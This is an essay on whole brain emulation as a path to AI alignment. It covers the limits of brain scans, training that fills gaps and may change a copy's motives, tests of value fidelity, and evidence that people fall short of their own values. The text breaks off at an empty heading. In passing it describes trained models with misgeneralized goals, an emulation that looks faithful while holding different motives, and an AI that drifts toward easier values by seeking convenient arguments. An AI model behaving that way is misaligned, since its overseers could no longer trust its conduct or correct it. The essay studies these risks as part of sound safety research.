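Pope once argued from evolution that inner misalignment could help align AI. He agreed that human values came from inner misalignment, both with fitness and with people's own reward circuitry. But since humans are the only known creatures with human values, inner misalignment is also the only process known to have produced those values. He therefore thought it was odd to treat it purely as a threat to them, and proposed that researchers look for a kind of inner misalignment that would give an AI values compatible with ours.

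A reader objected that evolution was never aimed at human values and merely happened to produce them, so we shouldn't expect a second run to arrive at the same values. Rerunning something like human evolution with a different kind of creature would probably produce creatures that cared about one another and not about humans.

One of Pope's allies answered that the plan was to recreate the way values form during a person's life, not to rerun evolution, and that this process might be fairly simple and not very sensitive to details. The ally asked the reader to imagine growing up with a brain that rewarded seeing scuttling spiders the way it now rewards seeing small fluffy animals. The two versions of the reader would probably get along, and could agree to keep spiders in one place and rabbits in another. The reader was less hopeful, because people shape the surroundings in which they and their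 children learn, so small differences could grow. Nobody knows who is right, because no one has grown a second set of humanlike values to compare with human ones.

Someone copying a brain doesn't need to know how likely evolution was to produce human values, because an emulation preserves the values that one person already has. Even if rerunning evolution and her upbringing would produce those values only once in a million attempts, every faithful copy of her would have them. Duplicate bridge also relies on copying to give players at different tables the same hands. The organisers pass the dealt cards from table to table in a tray, since reshuffling would reproduce a particular hand of 13 only about once in 635 billion deals. Emulation has this advantage only if we can copy a brain without training a model to imitate it, because training would form the values anew and might produce different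 ones.

### Good values and other people's values

The argument from inheritance depends on the copy being faithful, so it can't be used to show that engineers could make a faithful copy. It also applies equally to good and bad values. A commenter on *Superintelligence 27* thought that human evil might come from our past as hunters and warriors, and suggested learning from elephants, which are intelligent but don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people every year. Accurate emulations of an elephant, a saint and a torturer would be equally faithful to their originals. A copy's values are good only if the original's are, and people often act against even the values they say they hold.

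Even a good person's values may not suit everyone else. If the quartet player's emulation controlled a city's budget, it might close some football pitches to pay for a concert hall and not understand why anyone objected. The reply assumes that designers want "human values", but a scan gives them one person's values. Wyeth doesn't believe that "human values" exist in general, and advocates only aligning one AI with one person.

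Eth hopes to deal with this by copying people from many cultures. He thinks that if they worked together well, they might come to embody what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Accurate copying would only supply the members of the group, who would have to achieve this together. They would still have to settle conflicts such as the one between the quartet player, who wants a concert hall, and the football fans, who want their pitches back.

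## Whether a brain can be copied without training it

The argument that an emulation inherits a person's values assumes that engineers can copy her brain without training a model to imitate it. With present methods, they can't do this from a scan alone, because a scan leaves out much of what determines how a brain works.

### What a scan leaves out

To map a brain's wiring, technicians preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another.

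An electron microscope reveals little about molecules. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it usually can't show which chemical signals a neuron sends, which receptors detect them, or where a cell has its ion channels, the pores that let electric charge in and out. These details determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. The resulting map also lacks the rules of plasticity, by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience, and the changes in gene activity that alter a cell over hours or days. It might therefore preserve existing memories without showing how the brain would form new ones.

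The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. They pieced the map together from five animals, so it isn't a copy of any particular worm's wiring. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls but can't yet follow a scent or learn like a real one. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons and recorded which others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. These chemicals include more than 300 neuropeptides.

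Better scans could supply some of the missing information. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells brain tissue so that synapses are visible under a light microscope, and it preserves labels that identify particular molecules. Nobody has tried it on anything close to the scale of a human brain.

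### How far emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. By late 2025 biologists had complete wiring maps of roundworms and of fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail measured about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a whole brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

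Recording neural activity is harder still. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In people, surgeons can insert a fine probe during an operation and record about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain individually. Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to infer most of what that person's neurons do from their structure.

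A model can have as many neurons as a human brain without being a copy of one. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, but they estimated the wiring from MRI and other whole-brain scans, without measuring any individual synapse in a real brain. They then tuned the model until its activity resembled brain-imaging data, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. It also predicted how people would rate emotional pictures, with a correlation of 0.655.

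In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint about suffering in digital minds, calls this the first time a complete biological connectome has run on a computer and driven a physically simulated body, and says mouse and human brains are the next declared targets. The demonstration alone doesn't show that the copy is faithful, because a body can move convincingly even if the neurons controlling it don't fire as a fly's would.

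One scientist quoted by the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, sees no consensus on how faithful a copy must be to be "good enough", and worries that people could give up their health or agency for a digital model that isn't really them. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the institute, thinks the most promising route begins with a small worm. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes human emulation within our lifetime as a monumental task that would require new breakthroughs and industrial-scale neuroscience.

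### Filling the gaps by training

Suppose engineers know how the quartet player's neurons connect but not how strong her synapses are. If they guessed, trillions of strengths would be slightly wrong, and the network might fall silent or have something like a seizure. It is easier to use machine learning. The engineers choose a score, such as how well the model holds a conversation, and a program adjusts the unknown strengths until the score is high. This doesn't require measuring individual neurons, and a person's words and actions are much easier to record than the activity inside her head.

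One critic of emulation research argues that every gap filled by training weakens the case for an emulation's safety. That case depends on the model having a human's mechanisms, but training supplies mechanisms that work, and these may not be the ones that person, or any human, has. Finding a part that does a useful job is much easier than finding the part a human brain uses to do it, and scoring a model for being useful is easier than scoring it for being humanlike or good. The critic imagines a model that matches a person over 30 seconds but slowly becomes an alien mind because it learns by an artificial rule instead of the brain's own.

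Models of small brains do lose accuracy as they predict further ahead. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. A model trained on the brain activity of one zebrafish larva predicted the next step better than later ones when the fish faced conditions absent from the training data. Brains are noisy, so even a perfect copy would show some of this loss. But the critic worries that a model will stop behaving in any way the original person might have.

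Engineers might avoid the problem by ignoring the slow processes and copying only the fast electrical signals. The critic grants that an emulation needn't include every molecule, but thinks that one without slow changes in its cells couldn't form new concepts or long-term memories. In the critic's view, it would be a person for perhaps a minute at a time, and about as useful as existing language models. At the other extreme, engineers could record the position of every atom and simulate the brain from that record without understanding how it works. The critic thinks this is possible in principle but hopeless in practice.

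### Three models of a fly

Researchers have set the unknown values in fly models in very different ways. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Philip Shiu, describe three models published in 2024, one of which is Shiu's.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,400 neurons and took the number of synapses between them from a wiring map. They used earlier predictions of each neuron's chemical signal to decide whether it excites or inhibits other cells. They fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used it throughout the brain. They set it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar sensors would drive a motor neuron for the mouthparts at about 80% of its maximum rate. With that number fixed, 91% of the model's 164 predictions about experiments, mostly on feeding and grooming, were correct.

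Fitting one number can hardly introduce a new goal, so building this model is close to copying a brain without training it. Researchers can use the model to identify which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts towards sugar, but its neurons don't fire until stimulated, its synapses don't change with experience, and it can't become hungry. It also leaves out most of the slower chemical signalling, which helps regulate feeding, aggression and sleep in real flies.

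In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues used wiring data to connect about 45,000 simulated neurons. They then trained the model to estimate motion in film clips by adjusting properties such as each cell type's resting voltage. The training objective included no recordings of fly neurons, yet the model reproduced known features of the fly's visual system, including cells that respond to movement in particular directions. This result depended heavily on having the right wiring and knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

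Training for a task can therefore bring a model close to a real brain, at least for vision. But Lappalainen and colleagues knew what the circuit was for and could check the model's output against the motion in the films. Nobody knows what training task would bring a model close to the circuits behind a woman's loyalty to her friends.

In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley and colleagues trained a network on flies' behaviour instead of using their wiring. They observed 459 pairs of courting flies and silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in the males in each experiment. The network had one unit for each type and learned to predict a male's movement and song from what he saw. When the data came from flies with a silenced type, the researchers switched off the matching unit. The network's activity had a 35% correlation with recordings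 from real neurons, even though it had trained only on behaviour.

Cowley and colleagues silenced neurons one type at a time, which gave them evidence about how each type contributed to behaviour. Engineers copying a person would have her conversations, emails and choices, but they couldn't silence her neurons in the same way. A model trained only on those records would have to match her behaviour without that evidence of what caused it.

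### Wiring and a task together

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied whether wiring and a task together determine what neurons do. They worked with artificial networks, whose correct values they knew. They gave "student" networks the same connections as a "teacher" but different cell properties, such as how easily each neuron fired, and then trained those properties. Even when students learned the teacher's task, their neurons often behaved differently from the teacher's.

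The students did much better when Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained them to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons. The students' other neurons then tended to behave like the teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns there were in the network's activity, not on how many neurons it had.

This is encouraging for emulation, since nobody will ever record all 86 billion neurons in a human brain. But the teachers were far simpler than a brain, and the students started with exactly the right connection strengths. A 20-minute recording during surgery would also miss most of what a person's brain ever does, probably including what it does when she falls in love or forgives an enemy.

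### Scoring likeness and scoring success

Fitting a model to a person's brain and training it to succeed at a task both optimize a score, but the scores measure different things. Let θ be the unknown values, *a*(*t*) the activity recorded from the woman's brain at time *t*, and *â*(*t*) the model's activity in the same situation. Fitting to recordings means choosing

$$\theta_{\text{rec}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_t \left\lVert \hat{a}_\theta(t) - a(t) \right\rVert^2$$

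whereas training for success means choosing

$$\theta_{\text{task}} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[S(y_\theta)\right]$$

Here *y* is what the model does, and *S* is a score for how well it does some job. The second expression has no term for her brain. If she would miss work to visit a sick friend, a model fitted well to her brain activity should do the same, but training the model to do her job might remove that tendency.

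Training for success can therefore lead to goal misgeneralization, as it can in any other trained AI. When fitting a model to recordings goes wrong, the more likely result is a model that works badly. But it can also produce a competent model with the wrong motives, if the recordings don't distinguish those motives from the right ones.

Suppose the quartet player visits friends in hospital partly out of affection and partly because other people will think well of her. Her inclination to go is

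$$u = w_A A + w_P P$$

where *A* is 1 if she feels affection for the friend and 0 if she doesn't, *P* is 1 if other people will know about the visit and 0 if they won't, and she goes if *u* is above 0.5. While the engineers were recording, both motives were always present or both absent. Her true weights are 0.8 for affection and 0.2 for approval, but a model with the weights reversed fits the recordings equally well.

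| | Others will know | Nobody will know |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 1.0, she goes | 0.8, she goes |
| The model | 1.0, it goes | 0.2, it stays at home |

More recordings of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake. The engineers would need to record an occasion when only one motive was present, or to suppress one motive and see what changed. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off. Researchers can do this in worms and flies, but they can't do it neuron by neuron in a living person.

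Researchers could instead try to measure how strongly affection and approval each influence the decision, by finding the synapses involved and estimating their strength from their size and molecular makeup. This is the main advantage of copying over training, because even if the measurements are wrong, nobody chooses them to make the model useful or agreeable.

Engineers would probably need machine learning even to copy a brain without training it. Zanichelli and colleagues propose training models to predict how neurons behave from what they look like, using small animals in which researchers can study both. Engineers could then apply the models to larger brains. The models would be scored on how accurately they predict neurons' behaviour, so the training wouldn't favour any particular goals. But human neurons differ from those of fish and worms, and this distribution shift could cause systematic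 errors. If the predictions made one kind of human synapse too weak, every emulation would have the same fault.

Engineers might also reintroduce training for success when they try to fix an emulation that doesn't work. They would notice immediately if it couldn't finish a sentence, but they might never notice that it cared slightly less about its friends. Suppose the first version has 500 faults that affect its skills and 500 that affect only its motives. If testing lets engineers find and fix 95% of the first group but only 10% of the second, 25 skill faults and 450 motive faults will remain.

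### Learning and innate drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, distinguishes between the parts that learn and the parts that supply our basic motives. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. He attributes innate drives to what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons with peculiar jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. By his estimate, scientists characterize about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years at that rate.

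On this view, engineers could work out how a small sample of cortex works and apply what they found to the rest. They could also test their version by seeing whether it learns. The drives may have to be studied one at a time, because understanding how the brain registers loneliness may not explain how it registers shame. Engineers could therefore build a very capable learner long before they had copied whatever makes a person care about others.

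Byrnes agrees with the critic that projects aiming at a full human emulation could easily do more harm than good, but he is enthusiastic about mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks a complete map would add little to what is known about learning, because thousands of studies have already examined the cortex. It could add much more to what is known about the drives, by showing which groups of neurons to study closely. He hopes this would help people build AI with humanlike social instincts, though such an AI would still develop its own values through learning rather than copy a person's.

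The critic is less optimistic, because any technique for copying a whole brain could also copy a piece of one, and AI developers could train that piece for their own purposes. The company Flourish, which the critic says has $500 million in funding, wants to discover the brain's core algorithm. Byrnes replies that most of what developers would want to know about the cortex is already available.

Commercial pressure could also lead a company that already had a good emulation to train a model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, even in "distilled" form. Distillation usually means training a smaller network to reproduce a larger one's output. A distilled emulation would be cheaper to run, but it would be a trained imitation of the emulation, and it could have learned to give the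 original person's answers without learning her reasons for them.

### Testing whether values were copied

Suppose an emulation of a woman can play her part in a quartet and remembers her childhood. It then has some of her skills and memories. To find out whether it also has her values, examiners need to give it choices that someone with the same abilities but different motives would make differently. They might ask whether it would visit a friend in secret, or keep a promise nobody else remembered if that meant giving up something it wanted. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so the examiners would have to record the woman's own choices before the scan. They would also have to withhold some of those choices from the engineers so that nobody could fit the model to them.

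A high rate of agreement means little if most people would choose the same way. The examiners should therefore also test someone of similar age, background and ability. If *q* is the rate of agreement with the woman's original answers, a better measure of how well her values were copied is

$$F = \frac{q_{\text{copy}} - q_{\text{other}}}{q_{\text{self}} - q_{\text{other}}}$$

The score is 1 if the emulation agrees with her as often as she agrees with herself, and 0 if it agrees with her only as often as the other person does. In the earlier example, she repeated 92% of her answers and the emulation matched 91.5%. If the other person matched 80%, the emulation scores about 0.96. If the other person matched 91%, it scores 0.5, but 200 questions are too few to measure such small differences reliably.

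The examiners also need to know that their test can detect a bad copy. They could weaken an emulation's affection for its friends by a third, leave its skills alone, and see whether people who didn't know about the change noticed it. If nobody noticed, a normal emulation's good result would be weak evidence that it had been copied well. But doing this to a copy of a person would be morally hard to justify, so the first trials should use animals.

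Genetically identical mice show stable differences in anxiety and sociability. Researchers could observe 50 such mice, scan their brains, emulate each one and see whether the copies of the sociable mice were sociable too. A generic mouse model would fail this test even if it got the average right, because it would behave the same way for all 50. Researchers could also silence certain neurons in some of the mice before scanning them, then silence the same neurons in the copies. If the copies were sociable for the same reasons as the originals, their behaviour should change in the same way. The data would be hard to get. Zanichelli and colleagues describe matched records of structure and neural activity from the same animal as exceptionally rare.

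A test lasting an afternoon wouldn't rule out the slowly changing mind the critic describes, so the examiners would have to repeat it over months. A faithful emulation would go on learning, so they should expect its answers to change about as much as a living person's do.

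## The objection that people fall short of their own values

Suppose an emulation of the quartet player passes every test of fidelity. It values what she values, and it breaks promises as often as she does. A perfect copy of a person also copies the distance between what she does and what she would endorse. Critics can use this against emulation without mentioning evolution:

1. A faithful emulation behaves as the original person would.
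2. People often act against the values they would endorse after informed and careful thought.
3. So a faithful emulation will often act against them too.
4. So the fact that an emulation has good values is a poor guarantee that it will behave well.

This objection accepts that the emulation inherits human values and asks how far those values govern anyone's conduct.

### What people would endorse

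In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A smoker may want not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt was most interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He described two addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean instead, while the other is happy to be an addict. A copy of the reluctant addict's brain would presumably have both the craving and the hatred of it.

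Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. Suppose a woman grew up in a family that disapproved of ambition, and she now wishes she didn't want a promotion. After careful thought, she might decide that she was wrong to be ashamed of her ambition. Her second-order desire would then conflict with her reflective values.

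Yudkowsky's account, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), relies on better thinking instead of higher-order desires. He imagines a man who wants a diamond and picks box A, when the diamond is in box B. The man decided on A, but in the sense that interests Yudkowsky he wanted B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what a person would want if they thought faster and had a better character. He admits that the result might be something the present person couldn't understand, might contradict itself, or might depend on chance.

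We can write *V* for what someone values now and *R*(*V*) for what she would value after another round of informed and careful thought. Her reflective values *V*\* are stable if more thought would leave them as they are:

$$R(V^*) = V^*$$

They are settled if, in addition, she would reach the same *V*\* by any reasonable route. Nothing guarantees that such a *V*\* exists.

People can therefore fall short in different ways. Suppose the members of the quartet take turns choosing the programme, and it is the cellist's turn. If the quartet player knows this but pushes for her own favourite piece anyway, she shows weakness of will. If she convinces herself that the cellist's choice would bore the audience, her judgement is self-serving, and she won't feel she is doing anything wrong. Or she may have no settled view on whether taking turns is fair when one player knows the music much better than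 the others. More willpower would help only in the first case.

### Everyday temptations

In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) studied how often people give in to desires they are trying to resist. For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, carried devices that signalled seven times a day. At each signal, they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, whether it conflicted with a personal goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or something to drink.

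About 47% of the desires conflicted at least slightly with another goal, but only 9% conflicted strongly. People tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they did. The share of all desires that ended with someone doing what they had tried not to do was therefore about

$$0.42 \times 0.17 \approx 0.07$$

This 7% includes very small lapses, such as eating part of a chocolate bar. People gave in to 26% of the strongest desires they resisted, compared with 11% of the weakest. Trying to resist made little difference to people who were very drunk. People were less likely to give in when somebody else was present (18%) than when they were alone (26%).

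The 7% doesn't measure how often people fall short of their reflective values. People might not endorse some of the goals on reflection. Perfectionists reported more conflict than other people, perhaps because their standards were unreasonable. The figure also leaves out everyone who gave in without resisting, including those who saw no conflict when they should have. People with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict than others, although independent raters considered their desires slightly more problematic (a result just short of statistical significance). The participants were also mostly students reporting on their own behaviour.

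Later work suggests that people with good self-control don't spend much time resisting temptation. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, pooled four other datasets, with 32,049 reports from 559 people. People who scored high on self-control felt weaker conflicts between their desires and their goals, and indulged more selectively, mainly when they had little to lose. Wenzel and colleagues can't say whether they do this deliberately or whether it follows from good planning. The evidence that people with good self-control avoid tempting places is mixed. If they do, copying their brains wouldn't copy everything their self-control depends on, such as a cupboard with no biscuits in it.

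### From intentions to behaviour

Intentions and behaviour often go together, but this doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned some people to a programme that strengthened an intention, and then compared what the two groups did. They measured each effect as a standardized difference:

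$$d = \frac{\text{average with the programme} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The programmes changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant ended up with a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64%. If the programmes had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

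*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports these figures alongside two later reviews, by Rhodes and Dickau and by McDermott and colleagues. In all three, behaviour changed less than intentions did.

| Review | Experiments | Change in intentions | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, many behaviours | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
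| McDermott and colleagues, exercise or diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Even these figures may overstate how much intentions change behaviour. Webb and Sheeran found 15 more programmes that hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, so some of the effect probably had other causes. Changed intentions also had less effect on habits and on behaviour that people had little control over.

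But weakness of will explains only part of the gap. People who intend to exercise may not have the time or money, and Conner and Norman note that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances. Others change their minds. In one study Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with less stable ones. The quartet player's long-standing loyalty to her friends should therefore guide her conduct, and her emulation's, better than a resolution she made last week.

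### Professors of ethics

Ethics professors think about right and wrong for a living, but they do not seem to live up to their values better than other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could check some of the answers against direct measures. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a summary of this research, Schwitzgebel and Rust say that ethicists behave no differently on average from other professors. In the one study that compared several kinds of conduct with stated views, ethicists were no more or less likely than the others to act on their views.

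Eating meat is the most striking example. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 60% of the ethicists said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal. An earlier analysis, *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat* (Schwitzgebel 2010), found that among people who weren't vegetarians, moral views had little or no connection with how much meat they ate.

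A single dinner is a rough measure, and someone may think that eating meat is bad but not very bad. Researchers later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists generally behaved no better than their colleagues. Meat was an exception this time, and Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) quotes the finding that ethicists were more likely both to condemn eating meat and to be vegetarians.

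Experiments also suggest that moral argument can change what people do. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* describes a study of more than 1,100 students at the University of California, Riverside. Half prepared for and attended a class on the ethics of eating meat, and the other half had a class on charitable giving. Campus dining card records showed that meat purchases fell only among the students who had discussed meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) found the effect again in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*.

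These results are compatible, because a new argument may change what some people buy for a while even if a career spent studying such arguments doesn't make someone better behaved overall. An emulation might have centuries to study ethics, but the evidence from professors gives little reason to expect that this alone would make it act on its conclusions.

### Batson's coin

Self-serving judgement is harder to detect by asking people, because those guilty of it don't think they have done anything wrong. In experiments published in 1997, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had students assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The students decided in private, and the stranger would think the assignment was random. In the first experiment, 16 out of 20 gave themselves the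 better task, although hardly any of them thought this was the most moral choice.

In the next experiment, Batson and his colleagues provided a coin and mentioned that most people considered flipping it the fairest method. Half of the 20 students flipped it. Nine of the ten who did so still ended up with the better task. The chance of a fair coin favouring them at least nine times is

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 1\%$$

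so some of them must have lost and ignored the result. If a fraction *c* of the losers did this, the expected share ending up with the better task would be 0.5 + 0.5*c*, and 90% would imply that *c* was about 0.8. Yet the students who flipped the coin rated their conduct as more moral than those who had simply chosen.

Batson and his colleagues later labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could be confused about what heads meant, but most of the students who flipped it still gave themselves the better task. When the students sat facing a mirror, those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task only about half the time. The mirror may have made them compare their behaviour with their standards, which suggests that they already had those standards.

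Ten coin flips are far too few to estimate how common this is. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people reported the result of a private coin flip, die roll or similar event and received more money for some answers than for others. On average, people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. For a coin flip, this would make *c* about 0.25 instead of 0.8. But people who lied in those studies usually took money from the researchers, whereas Batson's students left another student with the dull task.

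An accurate emulation of one of Batson's students would probably cheat in the same way and believe that it had been fair. Asking it whether it lived up to its values would therefore be of little use, and someone would have to check how the coin actually landed.

### Values that depend on the route

People's moral views may be less settled than they seem. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions, secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated, and asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

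This was quick talk with a researcher, so it doesn't show that careful thought would leave people equally unsettled. But careful thought could also lead the same person to different conclusions. Suppose the quartet player is torn between putting her friends first and treating everyone's interests equally. Let *w* be the weight she gives to equal treatment, and suppose that whichever view is ahead makes the next argument for it seem more convincing, so that each round of thought changes *w* to

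$$w' = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

If she starts at 0.55, she moves to about 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and then 0.96. If she starts at 0.45, she ends up at 0.04 after four rounds. The book she read last week might determine where she starts. Two faithful emulations of her could then reach opposite conclusions, and neither would be falling short of her reflective values, because she has no single set of them. This model is invented, and real reflection may be more reliable. But if the model is even roughly right for some questions, a more accurate copy wouldn't make the outcome easier to predict.

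### Distorted moral judgement

So far, the objection has assumed that people's reflective values are good and that the problem is people's failure to live up to them. The evolutionary debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss give a reason to doubt that these values are good. If selection would have led us to judge something right whether or not it was, our judgement is poor evidence that it is right. Philosophers have used arguments like this against selfishness, the desire for retribution and the view that human interests matter more than those of other animals.

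If selection distorted our moral judgements, an AI aligned with them would inherit the distortion. Dale and Saad think the results might be tolerable if our judgements are only slightly off, but that we should expect a moral catastrophe if they are badly wrong. That catastrophe would not obviously be worse than what people already cause by acting on the same values. An emulation would inherit the errors even more directly, without having to be taught them.

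The original complaint was that human values depart from inclusive fitness, whereas the debunking complaint is that some of them serve it too well. Someone who cares for her own children and ignores a starving stranger is doing roughly what selection favoured, and an emulation that cared more about spreading genes would be even worse in this respect. In the debunking complaint, inclusive fitness helps explain how a judgement might have gone wrong, but the standard that the judgement fails to meet is a moral one.

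Debunking arguments are a reason not to treat anyone's current moral opinions as final. They don't favor an AI trained to follow human preferences over an emulation, because the AI would inherit the same errors.

Evolved minds can at least criticize their own values. In an online debate about basing AI alignment on evolutionary psychology, one writer argued that a willingness to reflect on our values and change them is an evolved human trait. A critic answered that concern for all people is a late and strange development, and that deriving values from our evolution would probably lead to tribalism. Both may be right, since selection may have favoured loyalty to the tribe and also produced the reasoning that leads some people to reject it.

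The most ambitious debunking arguments would rule this out, because they hold that all our values are mistaken and that thinking can't correct them, since it has to start from those values. Dale and Saad say that arguments this broad are arguably the least plausible. Some philosophers think that what is right depends on our own attitudes, as etiquette does. On that view, an evolved origin needn't make a value wrong, though we could still reject a particular value on reflection.

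### Is the shortfall goal misgeneralization?

Defenders of emulation can reply that failing to live up to one's reflective values is different from goal misgeneralization, because those values were never a training objective. The agent in CoinRun was rewarded for reaching the coin, whereas natural selection never favored people for how well they lived up to such values.

This is correct about natural selection, so critics can't cite contraception as an example of this failure and have to rely on evidence like Hofmann's or Batson's. But an emulation that cheats its friends harms them just as much whatever we call the cause.

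The reply is also less convincing about upbringing. Parents who try to teach honesty can reward only the honesty they see. Their child may learn either to be honest or to look honest, and both lead to the same behaviour while the parents are watching. If the child grows up to flip a coin and ignore the result, this looks a lot like goal misgeneralization, with the parents' idea of honesty as the intended goal. Batson's experiments show adults who like to appear fair but avoid the sacrifice that fairness requires, though they don't show that his students came to behave this way through their upbringing.

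### Noticing and correcting

A stronger reply is that people can notice their failings and try to correct them, and an emulation would inherit this ability. Hofmann's participants acted on far fewer of the desires they resisted than of those they didn't. Some of the Riverside students changed what they bought after one class. Frankfurt's reluctant addict at least knows that he wants to resist his craving, and could ask somebody to lock the drugs away.

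How easily people can correct a failing depends on what kind it is. Weakness of will is the easiest to correct because people usually notice it. Self-serving judgement hides the problem from them, so they generally need someone else to point it out, or at least something that makes them look at their own conduct. Someone with unsettled values has to decide what she values before she can correct her conduct.

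Correction can also make things worse. Dale and Saad think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while the right change would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They also worry about a system that seeks out arguments for values it would find easier to satisfy. People do this too. Someone who keeps breaking promises may look for arguments that promises matter less than most people think. An emulation that reflected for a long time might close the gap between its conduct and its values by adopting less demanding values.

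One proposal is to divide power among AI systems with different outlooks and let them act only if most or all of them agree. An argument that misled one system would then probably not persuade the others. The same arrangement might work for emulations of people who disagree about ethics. It would be less useful in emergencies, when doing nothing is also dangerous, and it wouldn't correct a bias that all the members shared.

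### Trusting the next generation

Byrnes compares building AI to raising children to suggest that critics are asking for too much. If superintelligent AI were impossible and nothing else threatened humanity's survival, people would still hand the world over to the next generation without knowing what it would do. They would try to bring their children up well, but nobody would say they had failed for not first proving that their children's values would stay the same under reflection. Byrnes thinks we should judge an AI with a good disposition in the same way.

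The critic of emulation research who was debating Byrnes replied that we more or less know future people will have our values because they will be human, whereas building a new mind with values we like is a different problem. This is a fair objection to Byrnes's point about AI, but it makes the comparison more favourable to emulation, since an emulation would start with a particular human's values. If we don't demand proof of stable values from a newborn, it seems odd to demand it from a copy of a 38-year-old whose friends have known her for decades.

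But people take precautions with the next generation. They send children to school, and adults live under laws, courts and elections that limit the harm any one person can do. Young people also take over gradually and in large numbers, so one person's bad judgement seldom decides everything. The comparison supports treating an emulation as we treat other people if it lives under similar limits, but it is a poor argument for giving one emulation power that we would never give to one young adult.

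### By which standard?

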